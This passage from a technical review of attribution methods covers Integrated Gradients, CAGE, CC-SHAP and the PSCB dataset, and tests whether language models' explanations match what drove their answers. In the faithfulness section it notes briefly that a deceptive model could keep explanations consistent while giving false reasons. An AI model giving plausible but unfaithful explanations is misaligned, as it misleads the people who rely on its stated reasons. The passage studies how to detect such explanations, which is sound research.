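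The 29% is specific to short answers, where the first token has no generated tokens before it and later ones have at most 15. The share can be much larger when a model reasons at length before it answers. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, explained answers by the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model using another method, which passes credit backwards through the network. The reasoning tokens received about 80% of the credit, rising to over 90% as the reasoning grew longer.

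Nguyen then fixed the prefix by giving its tokens a baseline equal to their real embeddings, so that they never changed along the path. The new ranking of the prompt tokens had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the earlier one, and the two top-five lists shared 56% of their tokens. Fixing the prefix beforehand therefore gives different results from ignoring its credit after the calculation. This may be because the prefix affects how much a prompt token matters. In the translation prompt, "French" is needed to make "noir" more likely than "black" when the prefix is missing or faint, but it adds little when "Le chien est" is fully present and already makes the language clear.

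Nguyen also compared three scores for the same generated token.

| Scores compared | Rank correlation | Overlap of top five |
|---|---|---|
| Logit and log-probability | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Logit and probability | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Log-probability and probability | 0.47 | 0.43 |

If z_k is the logit of token k and p_k its probability, the gradients for the generated token y are related as follows:

$$\nabla \log p_y = \nabla z_y - \sum_k p_k \nabla z_k, \qquad \nabla p_y = p_y\,\nabla \log p_y$$

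Log-probability also depends on the competing tokens, so a word that raises the logits of "noir" and "blanc" equally gets credit for the logit of "noir" but much less for its log-probability. The low correlation in the last row is more surprising, because at any single point the gradients of probability and log-probability differ only by the factor p_y, which cannot change a ranking. The attributions differ because p_y varies along the path. Points where the token is very unlikely contribute almost nothing to a change in probability, but they can contribute a great deal to a change in log-probability.

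*Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) also treats the score as a separate choice. It offers one gradient method for a chosen logit, one for the whole next-token distribution and one for the model's confidence. In tests that removed tokens, the distribution and confidence methods beat established gradient methods in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset.

Sampled Shapley values would probably show the same kinds of effects. Fixing the prefix changed the credit for "black" from 3.5 to 3 in the invented example, and switching from log-probability to probability changed the division of credit in the film review. But sampled Shapley values come from prompts in which whole tokens are missing, so the sizes of the effects, such as a correlation of 0.63 or a share of 29%, could turn out much higher or lower. Computing Shapley values for the same 120 prompts would be a useful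 check.

### When the credits do not add up

OLMoE is a *mixture-of-experts* model. Its layers contain many small networks called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. As Integrated Gradients moves the embeddings away from the baseline, the router's selection can change abruptly, which can make the score jump. The gradients along the path do not reflect such a jump. For example, if a score were 0 on the first half of the path and 1 on the second, its gradient would be zero on both halves, and the credits would total 0 instead of 1.

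Nguyen measured the gap between the total credit and the actual change in score, as a percentage of that change, on 60 of the questions. When the router chose experts afresh at every step, the median gap was 56% with 20 steps, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. When Nguyen fixed the selection to the one used for the complete input, the median was 37% with 50 steps and 17% with 200. However, a word may affect the reply partly by changing which experts the router selects, and fixing the selection leaves that influence out of the credits. Exact Shapley values don't require a fixed selection, because they always add up to the actual change in score.

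Steerling-8B is a diffusion model, and the order in which it fills in tokens is fixed before the analysis begins. The model's gap generally shrank as the number of steps grew, to 13% at 2,048 steps in one version. The two models differ in many other ways, so Nguyen treats this only as supporting evidence that the generation process matters.

The rankings for OLMoE contained useful information even though the totals were wrong. They beat random rankings for 91% of the generated tokens when Nguyen removed the highest-ranked tokens first, and for 78% when Nguyen restored them first. The size of the error in the total correlated only weakly with success in these tests (−0.26 and −0.22). However, beating a random order is a weak test. The instability also makes the correlations between scores harder to interpret, because numerical error may account for part of the disagreement.

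### Following influence through the reply

"French" gets little credit for "noir" when "Le chien est" is fixed. But the prefix is in French only because the prompt asked for French, and fixing it excludes the prompt's influence through the prefix. Walker and Ewetz (2025) try to recover such indirect influence with CAGE (Context Attribution via Graph Explanations) in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*.

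CAGE starts from any method that can score the earlier units for each generated unit. It sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest so that the weights leading into each generated unit add up to 1. The result is a graph in which influence runs only from earlier units to later ones. To find how much a prompt unit contributed to an output, CAGE multiplies the weights along every path between them and adds up the products. If A is the table of weights, with a row for each receiving unit, the total influence is

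$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I-A)^{-1}$$

where I is the identity matrix. A contains the direct links, A² the paths with one unit in between, and so on.

For the translation, suppose the prefix is a single unit that depends on "French" and "dog" with weight 0.5 each, and "noir" depends on "black" with weight 0.5, on the prefix with 0.4 and on "French" with 0.1.

| Prompt word | Direct credit for "noir" | Credit after tracing |
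|---|---|---|
| "black" | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "French" | 0.1 | 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.3 |
| "dog" | 0 | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 |

Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with *row attribution*, which uses the same scores but discards those assigned to generated text. They treated each sentence as a unit and tested four Llama 3 and Qwen3 models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and five ways of computing the direct scores. One task used arithmetic word problems with irrelevant sentences added. For this task, *coverage* is the fraction of relevant sentences that receive between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share of the credit. The table shows coverage averaged over the four models and, for the larger Qwen3 model, the area under a deletion curve (lower is better).

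| Source of direct scores | Coverage, row | Coverage, CAGE | Deletion, row | Deletion, CAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.204 | 0.196 |
| Attention × Integrated Gradients | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.223 | 0.218 |
| Masking, change in distribution | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.161 | 0.158 |
| Replacement with predicted words | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.202 | 0.149 |
| Masking, change in log-probability | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.195 | 0.154 |

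CAGE had the higher coverage in 17 of 20 combinations of model and scoring method, with an average improvement of 40%. It also did better on every deletion test on all three datasets, by 11% to 16% on average. The gains were large for two of the methods that alter the text and small for those based on gradients.

The deletion results are better evidence than the coverage results. Coverage scores are higher when credit is spread evenly over the sentences a person would need to solve the problem, but a model may not depend on those sentences equally. A method could score well on coverage simply because it spreads credit along many paths.

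In another task, a model had to list three of five facts. CAGE's attributions for the second and third facts in the list also included credit for the prompt sentence behind the first. Walker and Ewetz interpret this as the model keeping track of what it had used so that it wouldn't repeat itself. But the graph alone doesn't show this, because the same credit would appear whenever the scoring method links a generated sentence to the one before it, whatever the reason for the link.

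### What each approach assumes

CAGE assumes that a generated word passes on influence in fixed proportions. The 0.2 it gave to "dog" is right in one respect, because if the prompt had said "car", the reply would have been "La voiture est noire", with a feminine adjective to match "voiture". But if the prompt had said "cat", the reply would have been "Le chat est noir", with "noir" unchanged. "Noir" takes its gender from "chien", and the product of two weights cannot represent which property was passed on.

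Rescaling the weights also discards the size of the effect. The prompt's credits for each generated unit always add up to 1, even if the model would have given the same answer from memory without the prompt's facts. A Shapley attribution would have a small total in that case. Setting negative scores to zero prevents any prompt sentence from counting against an answer. Walker and Ewetz defend both steps with a test in which raw scores grew out of control and changed sign as they passed through the graph. They report that relaxing either step always made the results worse, but in their figures for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, attention × Integrated Gradients did slightly better without the rescaling (0.346, against 0.351 with it).

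Fixing the prefix needs none of these assumptions, and it loses less than it seems to if the analyst explains the whole reply, because "French" then gets credit at "Le", where it first has an effect. But a whole-reply score can't show whether "Le" mattered for "noir". This is a serious limitation when a short answer follows thousands of tokens of reasoning, because a prompt sentence can get most of its credit for steps that didn't affect the answer. Explaining only the answer, with the reasoning fixed, instead leaves out everything the prompt contributed through the reasoning.

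Pan and colleagues addressed this with FlashTrace, which traces credit for whole spans of tokens from the answer back to the reasoning, and from there to the prompt. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps the whole reply fixed and compares two runs, one with the original context and one with its tokens masked. It divides the change in the reply's log-probability into positive and negative credits that add up exactly to that change. Compared with six other methods, including FlashTrace, DeltaTrace had the best deletion score on 10 of 13 retrieval and reasoning tasks with the same Qwen3 model.

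That result supports fixing the reply, but the test suits the method. It masks parts of the prompt and measures the log-probability of the same complete reply, which is the quantity DeltaTrace divides. A method that traces only what mattered for the answer could score worse on this test and still be right about the answer. DeltaTrace's credits also aren't Shapley values, although they add up to the correct total. DeltaTrace splits the effect of each multiplication in the network equally between the two factors, and Sundararajan and Najmi show that such step-by-step division can produce credits that differ from Shapley values. If a network computes x₁x₂x₃ by first multiplying x₁ and x₂, and every input goes from 0 to 1, the credits are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, while the Shapley values are 1/3 each.

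*Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. It first traces influence along all paths in models that reason about images. In one example, the image patch showing an officer's cap ranked 164th of 176 by direct credit, 51st by its strongest path and 2nd by all paths together. The method then computes exact Shapley values for just two units, the whole image and the whole text, with the reply fixed. It rescales the traced scores so that their image and text totals are in the same proportion as these Shapley values, which means tracing determines only how credit is spread within the image, not how much the image gets.

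A direct test of indirect influence would remove a prompt sentence, let the model write new reasoning, and check whether the answer changes. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this kind of resampling from its own method. Resampling measures effects on the range of reasoning a model might produce, while the paper's method removes units from one existing chain of reasoning and rescores the later units. Resampling takes far more compute and doesn't explain the particular reasoning a user has read. In the "dog" example, resampling would give a clear result, since a few new translations with "cat" or "car" in the prompt would show when the final adjective changes.

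## Comparing an answer with its explanation: CC-SHAP

A language model's explanation of its own answer may sound convincing without describing how the model reached that answer. An analyst can check this by computing one set of credits for the answer and another for the explanation, then comparing the two. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, turn this comparison into a score called CC-SHAP. They argue that an explanation can be faithful only if the input tokens contribute to it much as they contribute to the answer.

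The score covers two kinds of explanation. A model gives a *post-hoc* explanation after its answer, when the user asks something like "Why did you choose (B)?" It writes a *chain of thought* before its answer, usually because the prompt tells it to think step by step.

### From credits to a score

One question in the study was which of two sentences is against common sense: (A) "Lobsters live in the ocean" or (B) "Lobsters live in the mountains". Mistral's 7-billion-parameter chat model chose B and explained that lobsters are marine animals, adapted to the ocean and not to mountains.

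CC-SHAP starts with a Shapley value φⱼᵗ for each input token j and each output token t, using the probability of the output token as the value function. It divides this value by the sum of the absolute values for the same output token, then averages the ratios over all T output tokens:

$$r_j^t = \frac{\phi_j^t}{\sum_i |\phi_i^t|}, \qquad c_j = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_j^t$$

The numbers cⱼ form a *profile* of the text. If P is the profile of the answer (the prediction) and E that of the explanation, the score is their cosine similarity:

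$$\text{CC-SHAP} = \frac{\sum_j P_j E_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j P_j^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j E_j^2}}$$

It is 1 if the two profiles are proportional, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are exactly opposed. Rank correlation would be an alternative. The table shows the calculation for the lobster question, with invented values for three input words and an explanation of only two tokens, "marine" and "ocean".

| | "Lobsters" | "ocean" | "mountains" |
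|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values for the answer "B" | 0.05 | −0.10 | 0.35 |
| Answer profile | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.7 |
| Shapley values for "marine" | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Ratios for "marine" | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Shapley values for "ocean" | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Ratios for "ocean" | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Explanation profile | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The score is 0.10/(0.735 × 0.6) = 0.23. It is low because the answer depends mostly on "mountains", while the explanation depends more on the other two words.

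The prompt for a post-hoc explanation also contains the answer and the question "Why did you choose (B)?" The prompt for the answer doesn't contain these tokens, so the comparison has to leave them out.

Dividing by the sum of absolute values has no effect on a one-token answer, because cosine similarity does not depend on scale. In a text of several tokens, it determines how much each one counts. The division also cancels an error in the paper's printed Shapley formula, which omits the factor 1/N for N input tokens and so makes every value N times too large.

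### Adding values or averaging ratios

Suppose two input tokens have Shapley values of (4, 0) for one output token and (0, 0.1) for the next. Adding them gives (4, 0.1), so the first input token receives 98% of the credit. The ratios for the two output tokens are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so averaging them gives each input token half the credit. If the answer's profile is (1, 0), its cosine similarity with the explanation's profile is 1.00 using sums and 0.71 using averaged ratios.

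The two methods differ only in the weight they give each output token. Let Aₜ = Σᵢ|φᵢᵗ| be the total size of the prompt's credits for output token t. Then

$$\sum_t \phi_j^t = \sum_t A_t\, r_j^t$$

A sum therefore weights each output token by how strongly the prompt affects it, while CC-SHAP gives every output token the same weight.

Summing attributions over the output tokens is the right way to measure which parts of the prompt made the whole reply likely. If the score is log-probability, the sums are exact Shapley values for the reply, by linearity. But a few output tokens can dominate the sums. If the explanation copies a rare name from the question, that name may receive most of the credit, and the rest of the explanation then has little effect on the comparison.

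An input token's averaged ratio is its share of the prompt's influence on a typical output token. Averaging ratios prevents one name from deciding the result, but it gives more weight to output tokens that hardly depend on the prompt. After "lobsters are marine", the model can predict "animals" from the preceding words alone. The prompt's credits for "animals" will be small and may consist largely of sampling error, yet their ratios count as much as those for "marine". If 80 of an explanation's 100 tokens depend this little on the prompt, they determine four fifths of its profile.

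Parcalabescu and Frank added a check for output tokens with almost no input contributions, which they describe as very rare. Tokens with small but measurable contributions are probably much more common and still receive full weight. In *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, a follow-up on models that process images, Parcalabescu and Frank (2024) defend averaging on the grounds that all tokens should be equally important, but say they cannot show that it is better than other options.

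### What replaces a removed token

The original paper describes the input tokens outside a coalition as masked but doesn't specify what replaces them. The follow-up gives deletion and masking as examples of ways to remove them. According to *CC SHAP VLM*, the description of the follow-up's code, the code calculates Shapley values with a modified version of the SHAP library, which by default inserts "..." when a tokenizer has no mask token.

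The original study used models from the GPT-2, Llama 2, Mistral and Falcon families, whose standard tokenizers have no mask token. It therefore most likely replaced removed tokens with "...", unless the modified code changed this default. With half its tokens replaced, the lobster question might begin "Which ... two ... against ... sense?"

*Evaluating Large Language Models for Phishing Detection, Self-Consistency, Faithfulness, and Explainability* (2025) adapts CC-SHAP to emails and uses a different replacement for removed tokens, the padding token. Scores from the two versions may not be comparable, because cosine similarity depends on the signs of the word credits, and changing the replacement reversed more than a quarter of those signs in Mohammadi's flight experiment.

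The removal rule still affects the score when the answer and the explanation use the same rule. For example, if nearly empty prompts inflate the credit given to the label "(B)" in both profiles, the score rises even though the profiles might not agree as closely on the complete prompt.

### Two orderings for each prompt

Parcalabescu and Frank evaluate 2p + 1 coalitions for a prompt of p tokens, which is enough for about two random orderings. One ordering uses p + 1 coalitions, from the empty prompt to the full one. A second ordering shares the empty and full prompts with the first and usually adds p − 1 more coalitions, for a total of 2p. For a 40-token prompt, they evaluate 81 of roughly 1.1 trillion coalitions.

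With two independent orderings, each credit is the average of two samples. If each of the 40 tokens has a true credit of 0.25 for some output token, and the samples have a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error is 0.5/√2 ≈ 0.35, which is larger than the credit. Pairing an ordering with its reverse would remove some of this error.

Such errors usually lower the score. If the answer and the explanation have identical true profiles, and the errors in the two estimates are independent, the expected cosine similarity is roughly

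$$\frac{\sum_j \phi_j^2}{\sum_j \phi_j^2 + \sum_j \operatorname{Var}(\hat\phi_j)}$$

where φ̂ⱼ is the estimated credit. In the 40-token example, this is 0.0625/(0.0625 + 0.125) = 0.33 instead of 1. The explanation's profile may contain less error because it averages over many output tokens, although those tokens share the same coalitions. If the software also used the same orderings for the answer and the explanation, some errors could match and raise the score instead.

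### Why stable averages are not enough

Parcalabescu and Frank repeated the common-sense task three times with seven of their models. The average CC-SHAP score for 100 examples changed little between runs, while the results of earlier tests varied considerably. They conclude that CC-SHAP is more robust, because the input contributions stay almost the same even when the model writes a different explanation.

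An average over 100 examples can be stable even if the individual scores are not. If each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.3, the average has a standard error of only 0.03. Repeating the measurement does not remove systematic error, however. In the 40-token example, every run would give an average near 0.33, although the true similarity is 1. The removal rule could also distort the scores in the same way every time.

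An analyst could check individual credits for sampling error by recomputing both profiles with new coalitions while keeping the answer and the explanation fixed. For very short prompts, the analyst could instead compare the estimates with exact Shapley values.

Some evidence suggests that individual attributions can be badly wrong for this purpose. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) tests pairs of common-sense statements that differ in a few words, using a Gemma 2 chat model with 2 billion parameters. In the counterfactual cases, SHAP gave the changed words a higher average score than the other words only 12% of the time. The paper's explanation is that SHAP creates unfamiliar inputs. Part of the discrepancy may have another cause, because replacing "ocean" with "mountains" is a different intervention from leaving a gap. Still, someone who used these scores to find the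 words that distinguish the two statements would usually pick the wrong ones.

### Results for 11 older models

The original study covers GPT-2 and ten models from the Llama 2, Mistral and Falcon families. The ten form five pairs, each with a *base* model, trained mainly to predict text, and a chat model, trained further to follow instructions. Newer models have since overtaken all eleven.

The paper uses five tasks with 100 examples each. The tasks are deciding whether one statement follows from another, answering common-sense questions (including the lobster question), judging causes, working out what a pronoun refers to, and putting five objects in order from a list of clues. The table shows the paper's scores averaged over all five tasks.

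| Model | Post-hoc, base | Post-hoc, chat | Chain of thought, base | Chain of thought, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | −0.09 | 0.06 | −0.09 | 0.01 |
| Llama 2 13B | −0.10 | 0.14 | −0.08 | 0.04 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.14 | 0.14 | −0.12 | 0.11 |
| Falcon 7B | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Falcon 40B | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| GPT-2 | −0.01 | | 0.10 | |

The chat model scored higher than its base version in 22 of the 25 combinations of task and model pair for post-hoc explanations, and in 17 for chains of thought. The pattern is clear for Llama 2 and Mistral but less consistent for Falcon.

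Training to follow instructions may make explanations more consistent with answers, but the prompt format could also raise CC-SHAP scores. Chat prompts contain template tokens, which received much of the credit in Nguyen's experiment. If CC-SHAP's profiles include these tokens, large credits for the same ones in both profiles would raise the score. Recomputing the scores using only the words of the question would test this.

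Parcalabescu and Frank found no trend with model size but say they cannot exclude one. Only Llama 2 and Falcon appear in two sizes, and the averages do not change consistently with size. The larger Llama 2 chat model has a higher post-hoc average than the smaller one (0.14 versus 0.06), while the larger Falcon chat model has a lower one (0.13 versus 0.17).

All the averages are close to zero, but it is hard to say how inconsistent the models are. Sampling error can pull a high score towards zero, and without a set of explanations known to be faithful, we don't know what score a faithful explanation would get.

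CC-SHAP took around four minutes per example. At that speed, the 5,500 combinations of model and example would take about 15 days on a single machine for each kind of explanation.

### Agreement with earlier tests

Most earlier tests edit the input or the model's reasoning and check whether the answer changes. *Counterfactual Edits* inserts words into the question. If the inserted words change the answer and the new explanation doesn't mention them, the explanation fails. *Biasing Features* adds a hint such as "I think the answer is A" and applies a similar rule. Another group of tests alters the chain of thought by cutting it short, adding a mistake, replacing it with dots or paraphrasing it. A changed answer counts as a pass for the first three edits and as a failure for paraphrasing.

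These tests disagree widely on the same models and data. When Llama 2 7B judged whether one statement follows from another, the share of its explanations that passed ranged from 1% with Biasing Features to 65% with Counterfactual Edits. Results can differ because some tests pass a model when its answer stays the same after an edit, and others fail it. GPT-2's answers hardly change after edits, so with chains of thought on the same task it passed Biasing Features and the paraphrase test every time and failed the other three every time.

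Parcalabescu and Frank report that CC-SHAP agrees most often with Counterfactual Edits, but the agreement is weak. Across the 55 combinations of model and task, the correlation between CC-SHAP and passing that test ranges from −0.23 to 0.42, with an average of 0.07. The correlation is at least 0.1 in 23 combinations. With 100 examples per combination, chance would produce about nine such results, so there is probably some relationship, but it is too weak for one measure to replace the other.

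They also applied CC-SHAP before and after inserting "outside" into a question about reading. The insertion left the answer's profile similar in the four larger models they examined, but changed the explanation's profile. They conclude that the explanation deserves more attention than earlier tests gave it. However, the edit can also change the explanation's wording, and new output tokens change the profile even if the model relies on the question in the same way.

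### Models that also process images

In the follow-up, Parcalabescu and Frank extend CC-SHAP to four models that accept images, each with about 7 billion parameters. The units include image patches as well as text tokens. The image mattered more when the models explained an answer than when they gave it. On VQA, a set of questions about images, text received 85% to 97% of the total absolute credit for the answers and 63% to 84% for the post-hoc explanations.

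mPLUG-Owl3, the newest of the four, had the smallest shift, from 85% to 83%, and the highest CC-SHAP score on VQA, 0.43. The other three scored between −0.07 and 0.22. On multiple-choice questions about image captions, those three had slightly negative averages, while mPLUG-Owl3 had 0.12. Each example took 7 to 25 minutes, partly because images add many tokens.

An explanation can rely more on the image than the answer does without being misleading. When asked where a horse was, one model answered "On sidewalk", then explained its answer by describing the rider, the cars and the traffic lights. Describing a scene has to draw on more of the image than giving a two-word answer does.

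### Self-consistency and faithfulness

Parcalabescu and Frank define a faithful explanation as one that accurately represents the reasoning process behind the answer. They argue that neither CC-SHAP nor the earlier tests can establish faithfulness, because they all measure *self-consistency*, which for CC-SHAP means that the same inputs drive the answer and the explanation. They consider self-consistency necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, because different internal processes can respond to the same inputs. A model could even use separate parameters for answering and explaining, and a deceptive model could keep its explanations consistent with its answers.

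An explanation can get a high score and still give a false reason for the answer, because CC-SHAP does not evaluate the explanation's meaning. In the lobster question, suppose the model chose B because lobsters do not live in mountains, but explained that it chose B because "mountains" is a longer word than "ocean". The answer and the explanation could still depend on the same input words in the same proportions, which would give a score of 1.

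GPT-2 is a real example of a high score with little reasoning behind it. Its chains of thought on the common-sense task averaged 0.35, the highest score for any model and task in the study, but its accuracy there was 49%, about the same as guessing. In the paper's examples, the answer profile for the chain-of-thought setting also comes from a prompt that asks for the answer directly, so the score compares a chain of thought with an answer the model gave without it.

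A pass on a test based on edits is also provisional, because another edit might expose an inconsistency. Parcalabescu and Frank compare such tests to a long police interrogation, and a test of the model's internal processes to a lie detector. Human judges can tell whether an explanation is plausible, but not whether it describes what happened inside the model.

They nevertheless call CC-SHAP a step towards measuring faithfulness, because it requires no edits and comes closer to the model's internal workings. Both advantages are limited. The method needs no specially written edits, but it runs the model on dozens of prompts with tokens missing. It provides more detailed evidence about the model's behaviour, but it observes only changes in the output probabilities, not the model's internal processes.

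The claim that similar profiles are necessary for faithfulness is also open to doubt. In the worked example, "mountains" influenced the answer most, while the explanation depended more on "Lobsters" and "ocean". That explanation could still be faithful if the model rejected the mountains because it had linked lobsters with the sea. Explaining an answer often means stating background facts, and the words that prompt those facts need not be the ones that decided between A and B. In their follow-up, Parcalabescu and Frank acknowledge that nobody can say exactly how large the contributions to a good explanation should be.

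## Retesting self-consistency with other measures and edited models

Parcalabescu and Frank's results depend on one way of computing credits and one way of comparing them. They also had no explanations known to be faithful to test their score on. Two later studies address these gaps. One compares several measures on thousands of explanations. In the other, researchers edit a model's knowledge so that they can tell in advance which of two explanations is faithful.

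### The Post-hoc Self-Consistency Bank

*Towards Large Language Models with Self-Consistent Natural Language Explanations* (Admoni, Amir and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Post-hoc Self-Consistency Bank (PSCB). Each entry contains a multiple-choice question, a model's answer, five explanations that the model wrote afterwards, and word credits for all six texts. The questions come from the datasets ECQA and CODAH, which test common sense, and ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge, which test school science. Two Llama models, with 8 billion and 3 billion parameters, answered them. The paper reports over 23,000 decisions and 116,000 explanations, but its results table lists 21,445 questions, which would make about 43,000 decisions and 214,000 explanations for the two models.

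At four minutes per example, CC-SHAP would take almost 600 days to produce 214,000 explanations on a single machine, so Admoni and colleagues used LIME for most of the work. Like its variant C-LIME in MExGen, LIME removes random tokens from the prompt, scores the resulting prompts, and fits a linear function whose coefficients are the credits. Unlike KernelSHAP, it weights these prompts by how close they are to the original, so its credits need not add up to the change in the score.

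For each text, Admoni and colleagues ran 500 altered prompts in which padding tokens replaced the removed tokens. They kept the chat template tokens fixed. They explained the summed log-probability of the text, whereas CC-SHAP averages ratios over the output tokens. They repeated part of the work with Integrated Gradients, the method Nguyen used.

The padding tokens may matter. *LIME-LLM* (2026) describes a variant of LIME that fills the gaps with fluent alternatives. On a set of film reviews, it scored 0.681 on a ranking measure where a random order gets 0.5. That was 34% higher than ordinary LIME, which must have scored about 0.51. The models in that test were classifiers, so the difference could be smaller for generated text.

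### Cosine similarity and rank correlation

CC-SHAP uses cosine similarity, which depends mostly on the largest credits, while rank correlation also reflects the order of words whose credits are near zero. Two invented five-word examples show how much the measures can differ.

| Credits for the answer | Credits for the explanation | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.5, 9, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.90 |
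| 9, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 9, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

In the first row, the answer and the explanation depend on different words, but the rank correlation is high because only the top two words have swapped places. In the second row, both texts depend almost entirely on the same word, but the rank correlation is zero because the other four words are in a different order.

The choice makes a large difference in the PSCB. The next table gives average scores on held-out questions, before any training for consistency.

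| Dataset and model | LIME, cosine | LIME, rank | Integrated Gradients, cosine | Integrated Gradients, rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA, 8 billion | 0.081 | 0.182 | 0.012 | 0.425 |
| ECQA, 3 billion | 0.015 | 0.225 | 0.023 | 0.367 |
| ARC-Easy, 8 billion | 0.142 | 0.120 | 0.014 | 0.456 |
| ARC-Easy, 3 billion | 0.061 | 0.207 | 0.016 | 0.432 |

With Integrated Gradients, the consistency score on ECQA can be almost zero (0.012) or moderate (0.425) for the same credits and explanations, depending on the similarity measure. Which model scores as more consistent also depends on the combination of attribution method and similarity measure. On both datasets, the larger model scores higher using LIME with cosine similarity or Integrated Gradients with rank correlation, while the smaller model scores higher using the other two combinations.

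Admoni and colleagues prefer rank correlation because it separates the five explanations of an answer more clearly. For the larger model on all ECQA questions, the worst and best explanations averaged 0.051 and 0.318 by rank correlation, but 0.077 and 0.087 by cosine similarity. But noise can also produce a wide spread. If five random orderings of 75 tokens are each compared with one fixed ordering, the best and worst correlations differ by about 0.27 on average, which matches the rank correlation gap in the PSCB. Scoring the same explanation twice with new LIME samples would show how much of this gap comes from noise.

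### Two attribution methods, two different winners

If self-consistency is a property of an explanation, different attribution methods should at least roughly agree on which of the five explanations is the most self-consistent. Admoni and colleagues checked this for LIME and Integrated Gradients on 10,880 ECQA examples. They report a value of about 0.2 for the top explanation and about 0.6 for the top three, and call this "moderate agreement".

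Chance would produce these same values. Two random rankings of five explanations agree on the top one a fifth of the time, and their top threes share 3 × 3/5 = 1.8 explanations on average, or 60%. The paper doesn't define its top-three figure. If it measures how often LIME's top explanation is among Integrated Gradients' top three, chance would again give 0.6. Chance would give 0.1 if all three had to match, and 1 if only one had to be shared, because two sets of three out of five always overlap.

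The figures are rounded, so they could hide a slight agreement, but they are not evidence of one. Admoni and colleagues attribute the disagreement to differences in how the methods define importance. Sampling error in LIME could produce the same disagreement, since a noisy ranking agrees poorly with any other ranking, including a second one from LIME. Comparing rankings from repeated LIME runs would separate these explanations.

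### Training a model to be consistent

Admoni and colleagues then used the credits to train the models. For each question, they labeled the explanation with the highest rank correlation as preferred and the one with the lowest as rejected. They fine-tuned the models with direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of preferred texts relative to rejected ones.

With LIME on ECQA, training raised the larger model's average rank correlation on held-out questions from 0.182 to 0.206. Since the gain appeared on new questions, the preferences were not pure noise. Fine-tuning on the preferred explanations alone lowered the correlation to 0.107, so the gain depended on contrasting them with the rejected ones. Some of the gain carried over to other datasets. On CODAH, training on ECQA raised the rank correlation from 0.195 to 0.216 but lowered accuracy from 81.3% to 77.7%.

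The improvement did not carry over to other attribution methods. Training the smaller model with Integrated Gradients on ECQA raised its rank correlation from 0.367 to 0.419 when Integrated Gradients also supplied the test credits. The appendix reports LIME scores for models trained with Integrated Gradients.

| Test set and model | No training | Trained on ECQA | Trained on ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
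| ECQA, 8 billion | 0.177 | 0.177 | 0.181 |
| ECQA, 3 billion | 0.194 | 0.192 | 0.193 |
| ARC-Easy, 8 billion | 0.137 | 0.132 | 0.135 |
| ARC-Easy, 3 billion | 0.173 | 0.173 | 0.175 |

All the changes are within the margins of error of about 0.005. Admoni and colleagues say that improvements were also largely limited to the training method when they tested with KernelSHAP, but they give no figures for that test.

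The chance-level agreement between LIME and Integrated Gradients would explain the failure to transfer. If LIME's ranking doesn't predict the ranking by Integrated Gradients, then preferences based on one method are random with respect to the other. Admoni and colleagues argue that the models did not learn to exploit quirks of an attribution method, because cosine similarity also improved even though the training used only rank correlation. But both measures use the same credits, so a quirk of LIME that made the two sets of credits more alike could raise both scores. The failure to transfer is therefore more informative than the gain in cosine similarity.

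### Editing a model so that the faithful explanation is known

In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) tested the measures themselves. They changed a fact that a model relies on, then had each measure score two explanations, one that matched the changed fact and one that didn't. A measure's *diagnosticity* is the share of pairs in which the matching explanation gets the higher score. Random scoring would give a diagnosticity of about one half.

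One question is whether more people today are related to Genghis Khan than to Julius Caesar. One edit sets Genghis Khan's number of children to seven, and another sets it to eleven. The answer is yes in both cases, since Caesar had three. An explanation that mentions seven children should be faithful for a model with the first edit and unfaithful for a model with the second.

This question belongs to the multi-hop task, which requires combining several facts. The fact-checking task has yes-or-no questions about single facts. In the analogy task, the edits change the capitals of countries. In the object-counting task, they change what kind of thing an item is, and therefore how many items in a list belong to a category. In the main experiments, Zaman and Srivastava made the edits by stating the new facts in the prompt and asking the model to use them. They wrote the explanations in advance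 instead of letting the model generate them.

The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B, then those for Gemma 2 9B. The last column averages all eight values. All the measures shown except post-hoc CC-SHAP apply to chains of thought.

| Measure | Fact-checking | Analogy | Object counting | Multi-hop | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-SHAP, post-hoc | 0.55, 0.54 | 0.35, 0.90 | 0.55, 0.47 | 0.48, 0.56 | 0.55 |
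| CC-SHAP, chain of thought | 0.56, 0.60 | 0.32, 0.94 | 0.54, 0.51 | 0.49, 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.56, 0.56 | 0.56, 0.51 | 0.61, 0.58 | 0.51, 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.49, 0.41 | 0.58, 0.60 | 0.58, 0.42 | 0.44, 0.55 | 0.51 |
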